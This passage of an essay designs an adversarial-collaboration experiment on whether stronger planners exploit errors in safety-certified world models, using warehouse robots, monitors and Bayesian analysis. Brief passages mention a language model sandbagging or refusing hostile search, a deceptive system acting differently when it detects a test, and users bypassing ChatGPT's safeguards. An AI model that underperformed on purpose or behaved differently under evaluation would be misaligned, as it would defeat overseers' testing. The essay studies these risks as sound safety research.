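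*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a version of this with many models. The system starts with a set of possible models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the system drops that model, which leaves it more actions to choose from. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one model in the original set is accurate, because observations never contradict that model and so the system always obeys that model's limits.

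Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another car, with an unknown error in how strongly it accelerates. The car had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 under their earlier method. This result depends on the true error being among the candidates. They also made their models by modifying one model to get another, so the experiment doesn't show how often separate teams make the same mistakes.

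Dropping models is harder in the warehouse. A single slip doesn't contradict a model that allows slips on 0.2 per cent of crossings, so the system would need a statistical rule and could drop the accurate model by chance. The basic condition should keep both models throughout, and a variation can test what happens when the system can drop one.

### A runtime monitor

Engineers can derive a monitor from the verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that does this and proves the monitor correct. For a car that starts at speed v and accelerates at rate A for t seconds, the monitor checks that the speed has risen by At and that the car has moved vt + At²/2. If either check fails, the model doesn't describe what happened.

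In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer combined such monitors with a learning system for the same car-following problem. The car may take only actions that the proof covers as long as observations match the model, but it may try anything when they don't. Fulton and Platzer then made the simulator shift the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5 per cent, an error that the model didn't include. They trained policies for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps and tested each from about 12,850 starting states.

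| Training steps | Crashes with proof and monitor | Crashes with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 10,950 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 10,546 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10,561 |

This experiment is similar to the warehouse test but smaller, with a verified model, an added error and policies with different amounts of training. Crashes didn't rise with training. But the shift occurred at random regardless of what the car did, so a better-trained policy had nothing to exploit, and the experiment corresponds to the control in which the error brings no gain. Safety also came with poor distance-keeping. The protected car managed to keep a steady distance when started from only 2 to 4 per cent of states and fell too far behind from nearly all the others, though ordinary learning did even worse. When the researchers raised the probability of a shift to 25 and 50 per cent, crashes rose to 18 and 41 respectively.

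A warehouse monitor could count slips and stop all loaded ramp crossings after the second slip in 100 crossings. If loaded robots really slipped on 0.2 per cent of crossings, the monitor would raise a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time. At the true rate of 2 per cent, the alarm goes off within 100 crossings about 60 per cent of the time. But each slip has an 8 per cent chance of hitting somebody, so there is a 15 per cent chance that a robot has already hit somebody by the second slip.

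A faster monitor would detect the wheels sliding and apply an emergency brake before the robot reaches the aisle. If it stops 90 per cent of slips in time, the true risk of the three-ramp route falls to 0.063 per cent, which is within the limit. If it stops 80 per cent, the risk is 0.111 per cent, and the plan is still unsafe. The experimenter records false certificates whether or not the monitor stops the plan.

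### Repair rounds

Engineers will fix an error once they know about it, so proponents can argue that a single round of testing makes certified models look worse than they would be in use. In the repair condition, the third party plants 20 different errors in one model. In each round, a planner works through a new set of tasks, then the engineers trace every unsafe plan to its cause and correct the model.

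In an interval model, a repair can be as simple as changing a range and running the verifier again. For models that describe continuous motion, engineers may also have to redo the proof. In a later study, Fulton and Platzer avoid this with *verification-preserving model updates*, which change the model, the controller and the proof together. One update adds a noise term to the equations of motion, tightens the controller's limits to match, and adapts the proof. The study didn't include repeated rounds in which a planner looks for errors in the repaired model.

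The table shows what repair rounds might look like for two planners that start with identical copies of the model.

| Round | New errors exploited, 100 candidates | New errors exploited, 100,000 candidates | Tasks solved, 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 89% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
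| 8 | 0 | 0 | 88% |

The weak planner finds no more exploits after three rounds, although 13 errors remain. The experimenter should therefore run the strong planner on the weak planner's repaired model to see whether it finds more exploits.

If a planner finds a constant share of the remaining errors in each round, the number of new finds shrinks by a constant factor. The strong planner's first three rounds, with 8, 5 and 3 errors, give a factor of about 0.61. The number still to be found is then about

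3 × 0.61 / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 5,

and in this example it is four. This estimate will usually be too low when some errors are much harder to find than others. If the planner found about five new errors in every round, there would be no sign that exploits run out.

The last column shows whether the engineers ended the exploits only by making the model too cautious. They could also make a repair too narrow, such as correcting the slip rate on only one ramp. The planner would then exploit the same error on the next ramp, so the experimenter should count the original cause as unrepaired. If a repair introduces a new error, the experimenter should list it on a separate line.

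### Fitting the trend

Suppose each search planner attempts 3,000 tasks against the model with the single planted error and no extra safeguards.

| Candidates | Tasks solved | Unsafe certified plans | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 2,700 | 9 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 2,850 | 27 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 2,850 | 265 | 9.3% |
| 100,000 | 2,850 | 781 | 27.4% |

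A suitable curve for these data is

P(n) = 1 − exp(−c × nᵇ),

where n is the number of candidates, c is close to the failure rate for a single candidate, and b measures how fast failures rise with search. If b is 0, search makes no difference. If b is 1, the curve follows the upper bound for independent candidates, where an unsafe route wins whenever there is one. A value above 1 would suggest that the planner learns from earlier attempts where the errors are.

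The invented results give c ≈ 0.001 and b ≈ 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for b from 0.47 to 0.53. So as long as failures are rare, a hundred times as many candidates produce about ten times the failure rate. The interval assumes every task has its own randomly drawn floor plan. If many tasks share a floor plan, the experimenter should treat each plan's tasks as a group, which widens the interval. The experimenter also shouldn't extend the curve far beyond 100,000 candidates, because the failure rate may level off once every task with a useful ramp already produces a failure.

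The experimenter can include the other planners by replacing n with each planner's strength, measured in error-free warehouses. If a language model's result is well above the search planners' curve, it exploits the world model more than its general planning ability would predict.

The conditions can then be compared at two points on the ladder.

| Condition | Failure rate, 100 candidates | Failure rate, 100,000 candidates | Tasks solved, 100 and 100,000 candidates |
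|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, no safeguard | 0.9% | 27% | 95%, 95% |
| No error | 0 | 0 | 95%, 95% |
| Error without gain | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95%, 95% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95%, 95% |
| Ranges × 1.5 | 0.5% | 16% | 90%, 93% |
| Ranges × 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 78%, 86% |
| Ranges × 3 | 0 | 0 | 11%, 24% |
| Two models, error shared in a tenth of tasks | 0.1% | 2.7% | 91%, 93% |
| Monitor that stops 80% of slips | 0.3% | 9% | 92%, 92% |

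A safeguard can lower the curve without making it less steep. With doubled ranges, the failure rate for the strongest search planner falls from 27 to 3 per cent, but b is still about 0.5. If the curve continued, a planner with a hundred times as many candidates would fail nearly as often as this one did without the safeguard. Tripled ranges eliminate the failures, but the robot then completes fewer than a quarter of its tasks. Experimenters should therefore report the level and steepness (b) of the curve, and the share of tasks completed, for every condition.

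### Natural errors and a richer simulator

In the second stage, engineers build the certified model as they normally would, without planting any errors in it. A detailed physics simulator that models tyres, shifting loads and walking people replaces the grid as the reference environment. The engineers receive records of 50,000 trips by an ordinary planner, use them to set the model's probability ranges, and freeze the model before any strong planner uses it. Some teams could use standard statistical ranges, and others a cautious learner or an adaptive shield.

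The same ladder and safeguards apply, but the experimenter can no longer calculate each plan's risk exactly. In 5,000 simulated runs, a plan like the three-ramp route would cause about 25 collisions, while a plan exactly at the limit would cause about five. That difference is enough to identify plans well over the limit, but plans closer to it need the rare-event methods used for larger simulators. The experimenter will test far fewer plans than on the grid.

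Learned video simulators could help to choose which plans get those runs. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers such a simulator towards failures that are plausible under its own model, such as coffee beans spilling from an open bag. On 100 recorded failures of a robot arm, the steered simulator predicted 94 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for random sampling on the same budget. But steering failed to produce collisions in a driving simulator that had not been trained on them. Each video also takes several minutes to generate. Such a tool can pick out suspicious plans to test in the physics simulator, but a plan that it passes may still be unsafe.

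The experimenter traces each unsafe plan to its cause so that matched natural-error runs can follow. The two-model condition also becomes more informative, because each team now makes its own mistakes from its own data. If the experimenter finds 40 natural errors in the first team's model and ten of them are also in the second team's, using a second model would have failed to expose a quarter of those errors.

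## Which results would support critics and which would support proponents

Before anyone runs the test, proponents have to say how many false certificates they would accept. If the true probabilities always fall within the model's ranges, there should be none. But ranges estimated from limited data will sometimes miss the true values, so proponents might instead promise that at most 0.1 per cent of certified plans will be unsafe. They would meet that limit even if the failure rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent as planners got stronger, but not if it stayed flat at 5 per cent.

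### Six possible curves

| Undetected unsafe plans as planners get stronger | Side it favours | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily | Critics | The engineers made the model's ranges too narrow |
| Stay flat and within the promised limit | Proponents | The planners were too weak to find the errors |
| Stay flat, but few tasks get a certificate | Neither | The tasks were dangerous, so the verifier was right to refuse |
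| Stay flat, then rise suddenly | Critics | The strongest planners gained one ability that put a single error within reach |
| Fall as planners grow more competent | Neither, unless hostile runs also find little | The planners avoided dangers that the verifier missed |
| Rise at first, but fall after each repair | Proponents, if coverage holds up | The repairs removed only the errors that these planners could find |

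If the failure rate rose steadily with planner strength, that would show that containment failed, but not that wider ranges would have failed too. A flat rate of 5 per cent would support neither side, because the certificates would be unreliable for some reason other than planner strength.

If few tasks get a certificate and most of the refused plans turn out to be safe, overly cautious certification is blocking useful work. This result would support the critics' complaint that verified models are impractical, but not their claim that strong planners exploit them.

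A sudden rise in failures would be the most worrying result for anyone who relies on tests, because every earlier measurement would have been reassuring. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw similarly abrupt drops in true reward. In a planner test, a single error in the model could also cause the jump. For example, a robot may never find the ramps when it looks five moves ahead, but find them on every trip when it looks ten moves ahead. The experimenter can correct that error and run the planners again. If failures jump again at a higher planner strength, the model probably has more such errors that still stronger planners would reach.

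Interpreting a falling curve requires hostile runs, which can also mislead. A language model may refuse to look for harmful plans, or may search less thoroughly than it could. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognise features unique to the test environment and behave differently there. A hostile run that finds nothing should therefore count only if the same planner, with the same instructions, finds errors that the experimenter planted.

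The repair curve is better evidence for proponents if a new, stronger planner finds few exploits in the repaired model.

### When each side should give ground

Either side could explain away an unfavorable result indefinitely. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, describes this problem using the ideas of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A theory's predictions follow from its core claims and auxiliary assumptions together. When a prediction fails, scientists can reject an assumption and keep the core claims, which is sometimes reasonable.

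The proponents' core claim, that certificates hold whenever containment does, is a theorem, so no experiment can refute it. An experiment can only refute the assumption that engineers can achieve containment in useful settings. The critics' core claim is that strong enough planners will exploit any realistic model. If the tested planners fail to do so, critics can say they were not strong enough.

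Lakatos held that such a defence must lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true. Proponents who blame narrow ranges should therefore say how wide the ranges need to be and predict a flat curve in the next test. Critics who blame weak planners should state the planner strength at which they expect failures to appear.

The two sides could also agree on when to give ground. The figures here are illustrative.

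| | Critics give ground if | Proponents give ground if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Engineers built it in the ordinary way, and it contains natural errors | Proponents approved its wide ranges, and every plan also had to pass a second, independently built model |
| Planners | Candidates increase from 100 to 100,000, in ordinary and hostile runs | The same |
| Failures | The rate is below 0.1% at every strength, at 95% confidence | The rate ends above 0.1% and at least ten times as high as it began |
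| Coverage | At least 70% of tasks at every strength | No minimum |
| Repair | No condition | The rate still rises with strength after five rounds of repair |

If no plans fail, about 3,000 certified plans at each planner strength would be enough to meet the critics' condition on the failure rate. The mathematics does not require thresholds of 0.1 or 70 per cent, but an arbitrary threshold is still useful if nobody can change it after seeing the results. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a joint study by scholars who disagreed, one side registered 20 per cent in advance as a problematic level of support for restrictions, and the paper calls this benchmark "necessarily somewhat arbitrary".

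Each side would concede only a limited point. Critics would accept that the guarantees of cautious models hold in this kind of setting, against planners up to the tested strength. Proponents would accept that in this kind of setting a certificate is reliable only below some planner strength.

Certificates might be worth having even if critics are right about the curve. The experimenter can measure how much the verifier helps by running the same planners without it. If 60 per cent of a strong planner's unchecked plans are unsafe, compared with 27 per cent of its certified plans, the verifier is still useful.

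Critics might have to concede even if failures were rising. Suppose their other conditions are met and the failure rate is only 0.01 per cent with 100,000 candidates, but it grows tenfold with each hundredfold increase in candidates. Critics would have to accept that the model performed as promised up to the tested strength, but they could next test the prediction that the rate will reach the 0.1 per cent limit at 10 million candidates. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, that some reversed rankings are almost unavoidable, doesn't settle such a case. The paper itself says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern.

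### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(result if critics are right) / P(result if proponents are right).

Here, critics are right if strong planners push failures above the promised limit in warehouses like the tested one, even when careful engineers built the model. Otherwise, proponents are right. A reader who considers the two equally likely might assign these probabilities before a first test with natural errors.

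| Result | If critics are right | If proponents are right | Chance that critics are right, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures rise above the limit | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Flat, within the limit, useful coverage | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Flat, but few certificates | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 50% |

If the curve is flat and coverage is useful, the odds that critics are right become 1 × 20/50 = 0.4, a probability of 0.4/1.4, or 29 per cent. This result favours the proponents, but it is far from certain that they are right. The 20 per cent allows for planners too weak to show that critics are right. The 15 per cent in the first row allows for a poor model when a good one would have worked.

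A better experiment would change the reader's view more. If the planners had also found nearly all of a set of planted errors that resembled natural ones, weak planners would be a less plausible explanation for a flat curve. The reader might then cut the 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A flat curve would then put the odds that critics are right at 0.1, or a 9 per cent chance.

Negro describes a similar idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if the result is very likely when the hypothesis is true and very unlikely when it is false. His example is the 1919 measurement of starlight bending near the sun. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's predicted 0.87. Two expeditions measured 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45, both inconsistent with Newton's figure. A planner test is severe only if critics and proponents predict failure rates that differ by more than the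 experiment's margin of error.

Two independent flat curves, each with the original probabilities, would lower the chance that critics are right to 14 per cent. A second flat curve from the same planners in the same warehouse would lower it much less, because if the planners were too weak the first time, they would be too weak again.

Readers may reject these probabilities. Someone who thinks a flat curve has a 40 per cent chance of appearing even if critics are right should lower their confidence in the critics only from 50 to 44 per cent, so it is best for each side to publish its own figures before the test. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, part of a joint project on rival theories of consciousness, takes a similar approach. The theorists register their predictions, and the researchers then compare the theories with a Bayesian analysis.

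### Small worlds, weak planners and badly built models

A grid warehouse leaves out most of what makes the open world hard to model. For instance, it doesn't capture how people change their habits once robots arrive. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a parallel in economics, the Lucas critique, which is the argument that a policy derived from a model of past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so we should assume that conditions will change.

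The objection that a warehouse is too simple a test weakens the evidence from a flat failure curve more than from a rising one. If careful engineers can't keep failures down in a warehouse, they will probably do no better in a city, which is much harder to model, but success in a warehouse wouldn't show that they could succeed in a city. Proponents can fairly answer that a warehouse certificate only has to hold in a warehouse. That justifies limited uses of certificates, but not using them to control AI systems that act in the world at large.

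Critics can object that the tested planners are much weaker than the ones people fear. In a small enough world, the experimenter can answer this by checking every plan instead of relying on a planner. The ten-junction model has about a million routes, and a computer can compare the certified risk of each one with its true risk. If no certificate is false, no planner can find a false one, however intelligent it is. But only a small world can be searched like this, which strengthens the other objection, that the test world is too simple. In a larger world, the experimenter can give a hostile planner extra help, such as a list of the places where the model relies on the least data. If the planner still finds no false certificate, critics have less reason to expect that a cleverer planner without the list would find one.

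A failed attack on a certified model is, on its own, weak evidence that the model is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about testing in general. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Proponents who accept this argument can't treat a few failed attacks as proof of soundness.

How weak the evidence is depends on how good the planners are at finding errors, which researchers can measure by planting some. Suppose the planners find 90 per cent of planted errors, and natural errors are equally easy to find. A model with one natural error then has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test, and a model with three has a 0.1 per cent chance if the planners miss each error independently. If natural errors are harder to find, both chances are higher.

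Proponents can object that a successful attack may show only that the model was badly built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that works as a black box is at level 1. A probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one formally verified as a sound simplification of physical laws is at level 4. An attack that breaks a level 1 model is therefore little evidence that a level 4 model would also break.

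Proponents should therefore choose the level and approve the finished model before any planner uses it. If they later called it badly built, they would be admitting that they had missed its flaws when they inspected it. People who rely on certificates in practice would have to make the same judgement, probably with less expertise. Having several teams build models separately also helps, because if all the models fail, one team's carelessness can't be the explanation.

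### How far the results would generalise

Adding domains such as a power grid, a chemical process and a computer network would reduce the risk that the results are specific to the warehouse. But each domain counts as only one observation in an estimate of how often certified models fail across domains, however many plans the planners submit in it. If the curve is flat in all of five randomly chosen domains, failures could still rise in up to 45 per cent of similar domains, at 95 per cent confidence. It would take 29 domains, all with flat curves, to bring that limit below 10 per cent. Researchers also tend to choose domains that they know how to model, so even 29 flat curves would provide little evidence about settings that nobody can model yet.

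*Held-out strength levels* test whether the trend among weak planners predicts what stronger ones do. The experimenter fits a curve to the weaker planners' results and publishes its prediction for the strongest planner before running that planner. In the invented warehouse results, the curve fitted to the four weakest search planners predicts a failure rate of about 30 per cent for the strongest, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 17 to 49 per cent. The strongest planner's invented failure rate was 27 per cent, so the prediction would have succeeded, though the interval is wide.

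A successful prediction makes it more reasonable to extend the curve a little further, but it can't rule out a sudden change beyond the strongest planner tested, especially if a future planner uses a kind of strategy that none of the tested planners could. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might one day justify conclusions beyond the tested conditions.

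Until then, the two sides could set an extrapolation limit in advance. They might agree that a result applies only to planners of the same kind, with up to ten times as many candidates as the strongest one tested. Anyone who wanted to use a stronger planner would have to run the test again. The factor of ten would be a judgement too, but a published limit would stop people from citing an old result in support of a much stronger system.

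### Agreeing on terms beforehand

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains that opponents should write their terms down because a result they could not explain in advance becomes much easier to explain once they know it. He and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed about an effect in visual perception, so he designed experiments that she agreed would contradict her theory if they came out as he expected. They did, but each time she found a plausible reason within minutes why the result fitted her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. He called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit".

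*Preregistration* means publishing the predictions, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design the study together. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, they identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement, jointly gather that evidence and publish it whoever is right. The bet on an unpickable lock shows that people on both sides of this dispute can agree on terms in advance, including what happens if the result is unclear.

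Research on consciousness provides a large precedent. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a test of two rival theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories helped write the criteria for passing and failing, and researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people looking at images, and refined their analysis on a third of the participants before applying it to the rest.

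Important predictions of both theories failed. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second was missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but they did not. Ferrante and colleagues let each side publish its own interpretation and asked readers to weigh the evidence, rather than giving a verdict.

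Critics of the method could say that it produces too little for years of work. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that such projects are slow and expensive, and that theorists may simply revise their theories afterwards. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the measurements are a bigger problem than the theories. Cost and measurement should both be easier to manage in a planner test, because simulated robots cost far less than brain scans and, in a small grid, a computer can calculate whether each certificate was true.

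Another risk is that opponents agree on a test that hardly matters to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that when every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the test may end up focusing on peripheral predictions that the theorists have little confidence in. In the planner dispute, the two sides could easily agree to measure how the planning horizon affects failures in a grid with planted errors, but this would not test their main disagreement, which is about natural errors in carefully built models. Ferrante and colleagues weighted each prediction partly by how central it was to its theory, and a planner test could do the same.

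Each side could control the parts of the experiment it would otherwise complain about. Proponents would approve the certified model and its ranges, and critics would choose the planners and write the hostile instructions. A neutral team would run the trials and keep the records. Before the first trial, each side would state what it would conclude from each of the six curves. An explanation that a side hadn't listed could lead to a new experiment, but the side couldn't use it to withdraw a concession.

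Critics and proponents could adopt the rule in Kahneman's protocol that both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and that each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. Proponents could use theirs to test a wider model if failures rose, and critics could use theirs to test a stronger planner if the curve stayed flat. The researchers could also submit the plan as a *registered report*, which a journal accepts before anyone collects data, so that an undramatic result still gets published.

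Few participants would be likely to change sides. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent. Even so, 27 of the 29 would take part in another collaboration. However, everyone in the sample had completed a project or was close to completing one, and people who gave up might be less positive.

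The probabilities each side published would matter most to people outside the dispute. A regulator deciding whether to accept certificates for warehouse robots could use each side's figures and Bayes' rule to calculate how much the result should change the views of someone who had trusted that side's judgement before the test.
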